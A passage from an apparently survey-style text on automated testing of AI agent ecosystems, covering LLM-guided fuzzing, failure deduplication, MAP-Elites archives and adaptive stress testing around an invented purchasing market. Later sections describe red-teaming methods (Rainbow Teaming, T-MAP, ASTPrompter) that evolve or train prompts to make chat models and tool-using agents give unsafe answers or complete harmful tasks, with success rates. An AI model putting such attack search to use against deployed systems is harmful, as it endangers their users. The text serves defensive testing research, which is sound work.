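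Random changes work badly when inputs must follow strict rules. If a fuzzer scrambles a few characters of a C program, the compiler will usually reject it at the first check, leaving the later stages untested. Language models have learned from a lot of code, so they can write inputs that pass this check and reach later stages.

### What the models wrote

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (Deng, Xia and colleagues, 2022) introduced TitanFuzz, which tests the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. One model, Codex, writes short programs that use a library, and another, InCoder, rewrites parts of them. The search favours programs that chain many different library functions together. TitanFuzz then runs each program on different hardware, such as a CPU and a GPU, and looks for crashes or conflicting results. The rewriting added little. *Large Language Models are Edge-Case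 Fuzzers* (2023) reports that it raised TitanFuzz's coverage of PyTorch's code from 19.9% to 21.0%.

*Fuzz4All* (Xia, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to six languages. GPT-4 condenses the documentation into a prompt, and a smaller model writes the inputs. Each new prompt includes an earlier valid input and an instruction to alter it, write an equivalent or write something new. In 24 hours of testing the C compiler GCC, Fuzz4All produced 44,324 programs, 37% of them valid. GrayC, an older fuzzer, produced 104,326, 96% of them valid, yet Fuzz4All covered 19% more code. Variety apparently mattered more than volume or validity. This may not hold for agent ecosystems, because a compiler rejects a bad program with very little computation, while a bad scenario can use up a whole simulation run.

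ChatAFL, which Meng, Mirchev and colleagues (2024) presented in *Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing*, is the closest of the three to a test of agents. It tests servers whose response to a message depends on earlier messages. A streaming server, for example, accepts a request to play only after a request to set up. ChatAFL uses a language model to describe the format of each message type and add missing types to recorded conversations. When coverage stops growing, it uses the model to generate a message that might move the server into a new state.

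| Tool | What the model wrote | Gain over an earlier fuzzer | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TitanFuzz | Programs that call library functions | 51% more code covered in PyTorch, 30% in TensorFlow | 65 |
| Fuzz4All | Programs and formulas in six languages | 37% more code on average | 98 |
| ChatAFL | Message formats and messages | 6% more code, 48% more state transitions | 9 |

ChatAFL's two gains differ so much because a server can run mostly the same code in many different orders. Failures in agent ecosystems also depend on the order of events, so code coverage would probably miss much of what matters in them.

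Meng and colleagues also had the model write 100 messages and sent them to a server, which accepted 55%. About a quarter failed because they contained the wrong session number, which the server assigns during the conversation. The model used the right number once the prompt included the server's replies. A model playing a supplier would likewise need the real order number before it could send a convincing second bill.

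### Harnesses, and the present division of labour

Fuzzing a library requires a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the function under test. In 2023, Google began using language models to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source software. SecurityWeek reported that coverage of one small project rose from 38% to 69% in an early trial. By November 2024, according to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), the harnesses had added over 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 projects and exposed 26 new vulnerabilities. One had probably been in the widely used OpenSSL library for two decades. Another was in a function that a human-written harness already tested, which shows that running code does not prove it correct.

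A faulty harness can itself crash, so Google also has the model judge whether each crash comes from the harness or the project. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) presents HarnessAgent, which produced working harnesses for more than 80% of functions at about 22 cents each. In four of the libraries tested, its harnesses found six real bugs but also raised eight false alarms. Simulator code written by a model can also cause false alarms.

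Language models have not replaced ordinary fuzzing. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, argue that scanning code continuously with the strongest models costs too much for most projects and often raises false alarms, whereas OSS-Fuzz raises almost none. They work for Google, which runs OSS-Fuzz, but others divide the work similarly. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) found that agents mostly do the parts of fuzzing that need reasoning, such as writing harnesses and initial inputs. *AFL-ICP* (2026), which tests the protocols of industrial control systems, calls language models only before and after the fuzzing.

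This arrangement depends on runs that take little time and compute. GrayC produced more than one program a second, while a single run of the invented market can take 1,300 model calls. A tester could still try thousands of parameter values on the reckless scripted agents first, then run the real agents only on the values that made the scripts fail. But this filter would discard situations in which only a language model fails, for instance because a supplier's message persuades it.

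### Recognising a failure without a crash

A software crash needs no interpretation, and an unpaid order in a ledger needs almost none. But many agent failures appear only in the wording of what agents write, so a judge has to identify them, and the judge also makes errors. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) add in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that several answers from an agent may all be acceptable.

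TitanFuzz partly avoids this problem by detecting when two answers disagree, because it often has no correct answer to compare with. Huo and colleagues recommend a related method, metamorphic testing, which checks a relation that should hold between runs. In the invented market, swapping the names of two suppliers should not change how many of their bills get paid. Because the agents behave randomly, a tester would have to compare averages over many runs.

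### What could replace code coverage

Even the ordinary code around agents often goes untested. In eight of the ten agent systems that *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined, tests covered a smaller share of the code that depends on the language model than of the whole project. Better code coverage would help, but all 20 purchasing agents could run the same few hundred lines whether they cooperate or ruin the market.

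Huo and colleagues say that no widely accepted standard exists for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. There are several proposals. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) measures how much of a workflow a set of tests exercises, counting agents, permitted and forbidden tool uses, and handovers between agents. *AgentAssay* (2026) takes the geometric mean of five measures, one of which is the share of intended language models the tester has tried. A set of tests that scores 100% on four measures and 20% on the fifth gets 72% overall, and a zero on any measure makes the overall score zero.

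*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to fuzzing a group of agents. A language model reads the application's source code and lists what each agent may do and the orders in which the agents may act. FLARE then varies the user's request, the agents' descriptions and their starting order, favouring changes that produce listed behaviour not yet observed. A failure agent searches the logs for faults, and a judge agent checks its findings.

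In one of the 16 applications, four agents make short videos. The director agent is supposed to end the process after producing the video, but a setting prevents any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the group never stops.

FLARE covered 96.9% of the listed behaviour between agents, compared with 87.4% for existing methods, and 91.1% of the behaviour within agents, compared with 90.1%. It found 56 previously unknown failures specific to multi-agent systems, while the existing methods found only a few crashes. Since their coverage was not much lower, FLARE's advantage probably comes more from its judge than from its search. A model wrote the list used to calculate these percentages, and behaviour missing from it cannot lower them. Altering an agent's description may also create a failure that the deployed group does not have.

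Listing behaviour in detail soon becomes impractical. The 26 agents in the invented market form 650 pairs of sender and recipient, which allows about 275 million sequences of three messages. Recording only the roles of sender and recipient reduces this to eight pairs and 512 sequences. But a tester then can't tell whether one purchasing agent repeated an order or all 20 did, so the tester would also need to record the share of duplicate orders. An archive can organise scenarios by these features.

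### Reducing a failure to its cause

Once a fuzzer finds a crash, it usually tries to minimise the input. It removes a piece, runs the software under test again and leaves the piece out if the crash still occurs. An input program of hundreds of lines may shrink to a handful, which makes the fault much easier to find.

Because agents behave randomly, finding which complications cause a failure can take many runs. Suppose a market scenario contains ten complications and fails in 60% of runs. If a tester removes one complication, the next run has a 40% chance of passing even if that complication had nothing to do with the failure. Five passes in a row would then happen only 1% of the time, so the tester might do five runs for each complication, or 50 runs and up to 65,000 model calls in total. If the scenario fails in only 10% of runs, the tester needs 44 runs per complication for the same confidence.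 Starting each run from a copy of the market saved just before the trouble begins would reduce the number of model calls.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, instead keep the suspected cause of a failure and change what surrounds it. Their experiments cover 22 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent, and always test a single agent.

ProbeAgent starts from a benchmark task and has GPT-5.6-sol build a "probe", which consists of a working environment, an instruction, a checking program and a reference solution. The reference solution must pass the check, and doing nothing must fail it. A separate session of the same model then reviews the probe. If the target agent fails, the model explains which action was wrong or missing, when the error occurred, what condition triggered it and how to correct it.

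ProbeAgent then turns the explanation into new tests, called siblings, which keep the trigger but change details such as the subject or file format. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet and stops without saving its report. A sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result. ProbeAgent attributes the error to the agent's general behaviour if there are at least three siblings and the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them.

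Of 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage and 94 had enough siblings for a verdict. In 48 of those 94 cases the error recurred in no sibling, in 20 it recurred in enough siblings to meet the threshold, and in 26 it recurred in too few. A convincing explanation of one failed run is therefore weak evidence of a general weakness. The verdicts are rough, however, because the agent normally attempts each sibling three times and one recurrence in those attempts is enough to count. With three siblings, an error that appears independently in 30% of runs would meet the threshold 73% of the time, while one that appears in 10% of runs would not show up in any sibling 39% of the time.

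Building valid tests was difficult too. In 1,451 rounds of construction, the automatic checks rejected 349 candidates and the reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common fault, present in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that made it possible to pass without doing the intended work. A manual check of 20 accepted environments still found six with a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

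To use this method on an agent ecosystem, a tester would have to look for a different kind of explanation. ProbeAgent searches for one agent's mistaken action, but the explanation for duplicate orders in the invented market would have to be a condition of the whole market, such as late confirmations.

### Removing duplicates

One bug can cause thousands of crashes, so fuzzers commonly group crashes by where in the code they occur. Agent failures have no such address. ProbeAgent instead turns each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, links explanations that are close together and asks a model about borderline pairs. Links alone are not enough, because failure A may resemble B and B may resemble C although A and C have little in common. A group K must therefore also satisfy

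d_in(K) − d_out(K) ≥ μ,

where d_in is the average similarity between its members, d_out is the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside the group, and μ is a small margin. If a group falls short, ProbeAgent splits it. In a test on 961 failures, dropping this rule reduced 505 groups to 23, one of which contained 650 failures.

The full collection of 1,244 failures formed 565 groups, 361 of which contained a single failure. Two human annotators checked descriptions for 30 failures. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar ones from other groups. If a person needed 20 minutes to study a case, grouping would reduce the work from about 415 hours to 188, still more than a month of full-time work.

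### When triage becomes the bottleneck

In software security, discovery already outpaces triage, the work of checking reports and deciding what to do about them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find flaws in important software. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the project had counted 37,966 findings by 2 November. The public ledger listed 7,349 of them. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates, 419 had been withdrawn and 193 had yet to reach the software's maintainers. Another 4,866 were with maintainers, and only 217 were marked as fixed.

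VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained 15 fixes between early September and early November, while total findings grew by almost 12,000. The ledger probably undercounts fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger omits flaws that partner companies find and quietly repair in their own products. VulnCheck also counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed.

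Even so, there is a backlog of candidate vulnerabilities to check. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand, and it names human validation as the bottleneck. Passing on unchecked reports leaves maintainers to validate them. Poireault reports that the maintainer of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, examined 34 of 45 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Some maintainers had earlier asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

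Repairs to an agent ecosystem may take even longer to check. If a tester rewords the purchasing agents' instructions to prevent repeated orders, the new wording could also change how the agents negotiate or respond to a shortage. The tester would therefore have to rerun scenarios that the market had already passed after each repair.

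## Evolving a varied archive of scenarios

ProbeAgent groups similar failures after a search has found them, but the search itself can also avoid much of the repetition. A loop that rewards only the most damaging scenario tends to return many versions of it. For example, if late confirmations cause a lot of damage, the generator keeps writing scenarios about them. Quality-diversity search instead looks for the most damaging scenario of each kind, and the tester defines the kinds.

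### The MAP-Elites algorithm

The best-known method of this type is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. In one of their examples, robot design, an ordinary search returns the fastest robot it can find, while MAP-Elites returns the fastest tall and heavy robot, the fastest tall and light one, and so on. The user chooses the features, here height and weight, and divides each into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell, and the grid of cells is the archive.

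Applied to scenarios, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Generate some scenarios at random, run them and put each one in the cell that matches its features.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy (a mutation) of its scenario.
3. Run the new scenario, then record its features and its score.
4. If the matching cell is empty, store the scenario there. If not, keep whichever of the two scenarios scores higher.
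5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

A new scenario often belongs in a different cell from its parent. This helps the search because a mediocre scenario of one kind may be one change away from an excellent scenario of another kind. Some cells may stay empty, and the archive alone does not show whether scenarios with those features are impossible or the search has not found them.

### Twelve cells for the invented market

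For the invented market, a tester could choose two features: the source of the trouble and the number of agents it affects at the start. Four sources and three group sizes give 12 cells. Partway through a search, the archive might look like this:

| Source of trouble | One agent | Two to five agents | Six or more agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | A buyer orders 100 boxes instead of 10 | Three buyers misread a delivery date | Ten buyers restock for the wrong month |
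| Hostile agent | A supplier bills one buyer twice | A supplier takes three buyers' orders and never bills them | A supplier sells every buyer stock it does not have |
| Technical fault | One buyer's confirmations arrive late | Four buyers see an old price | All confirmations arrive late |
| Changed rule | One buyer now needs approval for each order | Two suppliers stop accepting small orders | The payment agent rejects bills without a delivery note |

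A scenario's score is the share of orders that are unpaid or duplicated at the end of the run. Suppose the search picks the scenario in which one buyer's confirmations arrive late. That buyer repeated both its orders, so 2 of 42 orders were duplicates and the scenario scored 5%. The search prompts a language model to rewrite the scenario so that a hostile agent causes the problem and two to five agents are affected. The model returns: "A supplier tells four buyers that their orders were lost and asks them to order again."

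In the run, all four buyers repeat both orders, so 8 of 48 orders are duplicates (17%). The cell currently holds the scenario in which the supplier never bills three buyers, with 6 of 40 orders unpaid (15%). The new scenario replaces it, and the parent stays in its own cell.

Neither scenario makes the market fail, since more than 25% of orders would have to be duplicates, but the new one is a useful starting point. A later mutation might have the supplier ask the four buyers to warn others. If three more buyers then repeated their orders, 14 of 54 orders would be duplicates (26%) and the market would fail. A search that kept only failures would have discarded the new scenario.

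### Language models as mutation operators

MAP-Elites does not need a language model when a scenario consists of numbers, because a small random change to a delay or a price produces another usable scenario. Random changes to text or code usually produce nonsense. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared random mutation with a small language model on a short program with up to five bugs. With each extra bug, a random mutation became far less likely to repair the program, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The language model could fix all five in one step. It had learned from programmers' changes to real code and their notes explaining each change, so a similar note could steer its mutations.

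Lehman and colleagues then evolved Python programs that build simulated walking robots. They divided height, width and mass into 12 intervals each, giving a grid of 1,728 cells. Starting from a single simple program, most searches filled nearly the whole grid, but each needed about a million simulations, more than a tester of the invented market could run.

Later work dropped the special training. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) puts a few stored programs into a prompt and has an ordinary code model continue the prompt with a similar one. About 30% of the programs from a six-billion-parameter model were valid, and current models would presumably do much better. According to *MadEvolve* (2026), archives of this kind have become a core part of systems such as AlphaEvolve, which Paglieri and colleagues used for their personas.

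*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) also uses language models to label each text's features and judge its quality. In one experiment, GPT-4 evolved poems in 25 cells, formed from five genres and five tones. The total score was the sum of the best rating in each cell, with each poem rated out of 10. After 200 attempts, the evolved poems scored 130, compared with 76 for 200 unrelated poems and 99 for repeatedly rewriting the same starting poem. When the prompt asked only for a different genre and tone, some cells stayed empty, including limericks, so the researchers tried naming the desired genre and tone in the prompt.

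### Rainbow Teaming and its successors

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to prompts that make a chat model give unsafe answers. The archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. In each iteration, the search selected a stored prompt and a cell, and Llama 2 70B rewrote the prompt to fit that cell. A judge model then compared the chat model's answers to the new prompt and to the one already in the cell. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores partly because once a score reaches its maximum, the search can't detect further improvements.

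After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

The similarity filter is more relevant to scenario generation. It discarded about 24% of new prompts because their wording was too close to their parents'. Without the filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the overlap in wording across the archive, measured by BLEU, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had begun to reuse effective prompts in many cells, much as Nova Lite apparently reused past scenarios in MASK.

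A second experiment shows that testing a repaired model on a stored archive can give false confidence. The researchers trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse prompts from 12 archives, and the success rate of prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran a new search against the retrained model, however, the success rate reached 39%. An archive can still help detect changes in a system, as *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) examines. That paper defines detection of a change statistically because conversations with agents vary from run to run.

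Later methods have changed what the archive stores and how it is used. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts per cell and collected 10,418 distinct prompts against one model, compared with 100 for the older method, though more prompts do not necessarily reveal more kinds of weakness. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves attack strategies, which gives each cell a readable label that helps with triage. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an archive search to compare four generations of Google's Gemma models and found that safety did not improve steadily from each generation to the next.

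*T-MAP* (2026) moved from chat models to single agents that use tools, and its judge considers the agent's actions as well as its text. Before each mutation, a model reads the records of earlier runs to identify why one prompt succeeded and another failed. On average, 58% of the prompts stored in a 64-cell archive led the agent to complete a harmful task, compared with 33% for a search modelled on Rainbow Teaming. Records of actions therefore seem worth including in the mutation prompt, at least when the target is a single agent.

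### MADRID and the football team

The closest precedent with a group of agents is MADRID, which Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) presented in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. MADRID also inspired Rainbow Teaming, but it does not use a language model. It tested TiZero, which had trained for 45 days and was then the strongest system for a football simulation in which ten agents each control one player.

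A scenario consists of the starting positions of the players and the ball, and a mutation shifts them slightly at random. The position of the ball determines which of 160 areas of the pitch the scenario belongs to. For each area, MADRID stores a separate scenario for each of 51 reference teams, made up of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs. That makes 8,160 cells. The score is an estimate of TiZero's regret, meaning how much better another team would have done in its place:

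regret = V(R, T) − V(T, T),

where T is TiZero, R is the reference team, and V(A, B) is 1 if team A scores against team B, −1 if B scores and 0 if neither does within 128 steps. MADRID averages this over four runs.

Scoring positions only by the goals TiZero conceded would have favoured those that no team could defend. High regret means that a better result was possible from the same position against the same opponent. In the market, a tester could similarly use the careful scripted agents as a baseline and score each scenario by how much worse the real agents do.

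From random positions, TiZero usually did slightly better than the reference teams. In about 90% of the scenarios MADRID found, a normally weaker reference team did better than TiZero, and in about 70% it scored a goal. TiZero scored own goals, passed to players who were clearly offside, and failed to stop opponents who ran slowly. Sometimes its whole team ran back to defend and left one attacker without support, a coordination failure that testing a single player would not have revealed.

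The grid recorded where on the pitch TiZero failed but not what kind of mistake it made. The researchers identified 11 kinds by watching the highest-scoring scenarios. TiZero's players share one neural network and one goal, unlike the buyers and suppliers in a market. Each search run took 5,000 iterations and about eight and a half days.

Other quality-diversity searches generate test conditions for robots. *QD-MAPPER* (2024) creates maps for testing how groups of robots plan their routes. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, focuses on robots that work alongside people. His example is a robot arm that handles pots safely in a user study but drops boiling water in a home where the stove is far from the sink.

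### Does evolution beat a direct request?

Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if the search can move directly from cell to cell, because it could then try every cell. Language models come close to making this possible. For example, a tester can ask for a scenario in which a hostile supplier affects three buyers, instead of evolving one from earlier scenarios.

The evidence on whether evolution still helps is mixed. In the poetry experiment, once the prompts named a genre and tone, evolving stored poems scored about the same as requesting a new poem for a randomly chosen cell, although evolution did better with an older version of GPT-4. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score from a grading model. Random search and trying every combination both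 found successful edits in 48% of the 25 grid cells, while MAP-Elites found them in 40%.

Rainbow Teaming, however, provides evidence that evolution helps. Evolving trivia questions that a model would answer wrongly filled 97% of the archive's cells, compared with 90% when every question started from scratch, and the evolved questions scored higher on average. Evolution probably helps most when first attempts seldom succeed and near misses are worth improving. A tester with only 12 cells should compare evolution with an equal number of direct requests. At Rainbow Teaming's rate of 20 attempts per cell, each method would need 240 runs of the invented market and up to 312,000 model calls.

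### Chosen features and wrong labels

The search rewards variety only in the features chosen for it. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, one set of stories about a spy and a politician varied by which of the two was the hero, and many of the stories neglected the interaction between them. The market's grid has no feature for timing, so the search could fill it with scenarios that all begin in the first step.

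Some methods depend less on the tester's choice of features. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), a language model proposes the features and three ways of scoring success. The system tries each scoring method briefly, then continues with the archive that contains the most successes. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by the compatibility of their texts instead of using a grid. This avoids choosing features in advance, but like BLEU, it could count new wording as a new idea.

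Wrong labels can also distort the archive. If a model mistakes a technical fault for a hostile act, the scenario may displace a genuine attack from its cell, and the cell will still look full. In a small study for *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, a model and a person agreed on the category of 83% of the evolved texts, about as often as two people did (80%). At the same rate in the market, a person would disagree with about two of the model's 12 labels.

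Rainbow Teaming needs no labelling model because it chooses the target cell before the mutation, but the result may not fit that cell. A separate classifier counted an attack as successful only if the answer was unsafe in the intended risk category, and about 95% of attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B met this test. This supports the risk labels but does not check the attack styles. In the market, a program can count how many agents a fault affects at the start, so a model is needed only to label the source of trouble.

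### Lucky scenarios

The scenario in which a supplier told four buyers to reorder replaced the old one in its cell because 17% of its orders were duplicates, compared with 15%. If one of those buyers had ignored the message, only 6 of 46 orders would have been duplicates (13%) and the old scenario would have stayed. MAP-Elites normally runs each scenario once, so a lucky result can keep a weak scenario in the archive and block better ones. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (Flageat and Cully, 2020) notes that noise can also affect the measured features, which puts scenarios in the wrong cells.

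In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020), an archive of controllers for robot swarms held 2,937 solutions when the search tested each candidate once, but only 1,957 when it tested each one five times. Lucky test results probably accounted for much of the larger archive's size.

The problem is worse if the score is whether the market failed. Suppose the search tries 20 scenarios in one cell, each of which makes the market fail in 10% of runs. If each scenario is run once, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. If a scenario has to cause failure in at least three of five runs, the chance that any of the 20 qualifies falls to 16%, but the search needs five times as many model calls.

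Repeating every run from the start may also discard useful scenarios. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) found that heavy repetition limited exploration because it kept out unreliable solutions that could have led to better ones. The paper suggests that admitting varied solutions first and retesting them later is more promising. In the market, a tester could run each new scenario once, then rerun both it and the archived scenario it would replace only if the new one appears better.

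### One story in twelve cells

Even with correct labels and repeated runs, a full grid can contain little variety. In the market, buyers might repeat their orders because the payment agent forgot to confirm them, a hostile supplier said the orders were lost, a fault delayed the confirmations, or a new rule allowed confirmations only once a week. Each version could affect one buyer, three or ten. These combinations would fill all 12 cells, but every scenario would test how buyers react when they are unsure whether an order went through.

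*T-MAP* shows this happening with real agents. On average, prompts in 37 of its 64 cells succeeded, but all the prompts it tried produced only about 22 different successful sequences of tool calls, so at least 15 of the successful cells must have repeated a sequence found in another cell. More searching may not help. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, the archive kept growing after about 100 evaluations, but the average difference between its entries hardly changed.

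A tester can reduce the repetition by basing the features on what happens in the run, such as whether orders end up unpaid or duplicated and which role makes the first mistake. This resembles the coverage feedback used in fuzzing. Measures such as the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains, can reveal repetition that the grid misses.

A full archive may still lack the worst failure. Shihab and Afrin showed this on an artificial grid of 576 cells where they knew every failure's severity. After they found and repaired the failures in 96% of the cells, the worst remaining failure was 62% as severe as the worst original one. The share of cells covered limits how many serious failures can remain, but not how severe the worst one can be.

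To limit the worst case, a tester would need to know how different an untested scenario can be from the nearest tested one. If no tested scenario causes a loss greater than ε, every possible scenario lies within a distance r of a tested one, and the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

worst possible loss ≤ ε + Lr.

Nobody has a reliable value of L for language-model agents, because changing one sentence in a supplier's message may make a buyer order twice.

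## Using text likelihood to search for probable failures

An archive records how much damage each scenario does, but not how likely it is. A rare combination of events can therefore displace a common one that does slightly less damage, although most testers would want to fix the common one first. Adaptive stress testing avoids this by looking for the most probable failure. It needs a disturbance model, which assigns a probability to each disturbance the search may apply. Engineers can measure these probabilities for wind or sensor noise. For text, some researchers have instead used a language model's estimate of how likely a message is.

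### The adaptive stress testing formula

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set up the search as a contest between the system under test and a learning program that controls its surroundings. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance x and receives a reward:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | R_E, a fixed bonus of zero or more |
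| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the distance from failure |
| Any earlier step | log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the disturbance in the current state |

The program loses 0.7 points for a disturbance with a probability of one half and 13.8 points for one with a probability of one in a million. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The failing run with the highest total reward is therefore the most probable failure.

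The bonus for a failure has to be large enough that a failing run outscores an undisturbed one. Suppose late confirmations, which occur in one run out of 20 in the invented market, always cause a failure. Their log-probability is −3.0. Let d be the gap between the share of bad orders and the 25% limit. With a bonus of zero, the failing run scores −3.0 and an undisturbed run with no bad orders scores about −0.3, so the program would learn not to disturb the market. With a bonus of 100, the failing run scores 97.

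Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, and their probabilities came from a statistical model based on radar records of US airspace. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none.

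Encounters between three aircraft are closer to an agent ecosystem, although the aircraft exchange only a few fixed kinds of message. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. Each then had instructions to hold the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, which suggests that the search can find real coordination failures.

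Koren and colleagues note that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. That limit applies to each sequence separately, so ten thousand different failure sequences with a probability of one in a million each would still add up to a 1% chance of failure. The search can also settle on a failure that is not the most likely one.

The number of model calls is another obstacle. Lee and colleagues used 2,000 simulated runs for each two-aircraft encounter, and the same number of runs in the invented market would take up to 2.6 million model calls. Their search also returns to promising situations by replaying the same random numbers, but a language-model agent may answer differently the second time unless the tester stores its earlier answers.

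### Why messages need a disturbance model, and why it is hard to write

Without probabilities, a search tends to find failures that nobody could prevent. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car swerving into one's lane at the last moment. The equivalent in the market would be all five suppliers closing on the same day.

Even a disturbance model based on plenty of data can be wrong. In some of the near-collisions, one pilot suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues believe this is even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator left out the early alerts that real pilots get about nearby traffic.

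Messages are much harder to model than manoeuvres. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense, but even sensible messages seldom appear twice in a log, so a tester cannot estimate their probabilities by counting.

One solution is to search a short list of changes instead. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* for language models that drive a car on a simulated highway. Their search could remove sensor readings, add noise, shuffle the details in the prompt, remove worked examples or change the instructions on driving style. This gave 240 possible prompts per situation. When given each altered prompt five times, Llama 3.2 3B chose more than two different actions for about 60% of the prompts tested,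 compared with about a quarter or less for Qwen 3 8B.

Chakraborty and colleagues' reward for inconsistent or dangerous decisions had no probability term, so losing a reliable sensor counted the same as losing an unreliable one. They suggest adjusting the reward where sensors differ in reliability. A tester could do the same for a market, using measured rates of late messages or stale prices. But a short list of such changes would not include a supplier's plausible excuse for sending a second bill.

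### ASTPrompter

A language model gives each token in a message a probability based on the text before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole message. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used these message probabilities as a disturbance model.

In ASTPrompter, an adversary model adds text to a harmless Reddit conversation and a defender model continues it. A failure is an unsafe continuation. The defender is a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. In the main experiment, both models started as copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The reward for the adversary is

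R = αU(s′) + ζU(a, s′) + γ log p(a | s) / n,

where s is the conversation so far, a is the adversary's text, n is its length in tokens and s′ is the defender's continuation. U is the probability, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, that a text is unsafe. The first term scores the defender's text alone, and the second scores both texts together, because two harmless halves can combine into something harmful. The last term is the average log-probability per token that the defender assigns to the adversary's text. This is the negative of the text's log perplexity, so unsurprising text scores higher. The weights α, ζ and γ set the importance of each term.

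Hardy and colleagues also restate the general formula for adaptive stress testing, but in their version the distance term applies to runs that have reached a failure. This is probably a misprint, since Lee and colleagues apply the term to runs that end without a failure, and *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) does the same.

With a large enough bonus, the original formula ranks every failure above every safe run and uses probability only to choose among failures. ASTPrompter instead trades failure off against probability, so a fluent, harmless text can score higher than an oddly worded one that causes a failure.

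#### Training by preference

The adversary learns from pairs of texts. It writes two additions to the same conversation, the defender continues both, and the reward determines which addition is better. Each of the two resulting conversations then starts another pair. After three turns, one Reddit conversation has produced seven pairs.

For each pair, let y⁺ be the better text and y⁻ the worse one. Training compares the adversary's current probabilities, p, with those of the model it started from, p₀:

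h = log[p(y⁺) / p(y⁻)] − log[p₀(y⁺) / p₀(y⁻)].

It then adjusts the adversary to make (h − 1/(2β))² as small as possible. This trains the adversary to favour the better text more strongly than the original model did, but only by a fixed margin, which β controls. The limit helps keep its writing fluent. The target margin depends only on which text in the pair has the higher reward, not on the size of the difference. The improved adversary then writes new pairs, and the process repeats.

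#### More failures, at some cost in likelihood

The table compares ASTPrompter with other sources of text over three turns. Each row comes from a single run of the experiment.

| Source of the adversary's text | Unsafe continuations | Average log perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter, with γ = 0.25 | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Llama trained on known provocative prompts | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 5.7% | 4.42 |
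| Provocative prompts written by people | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Llama without extra training | 2.6% | 3.07 |

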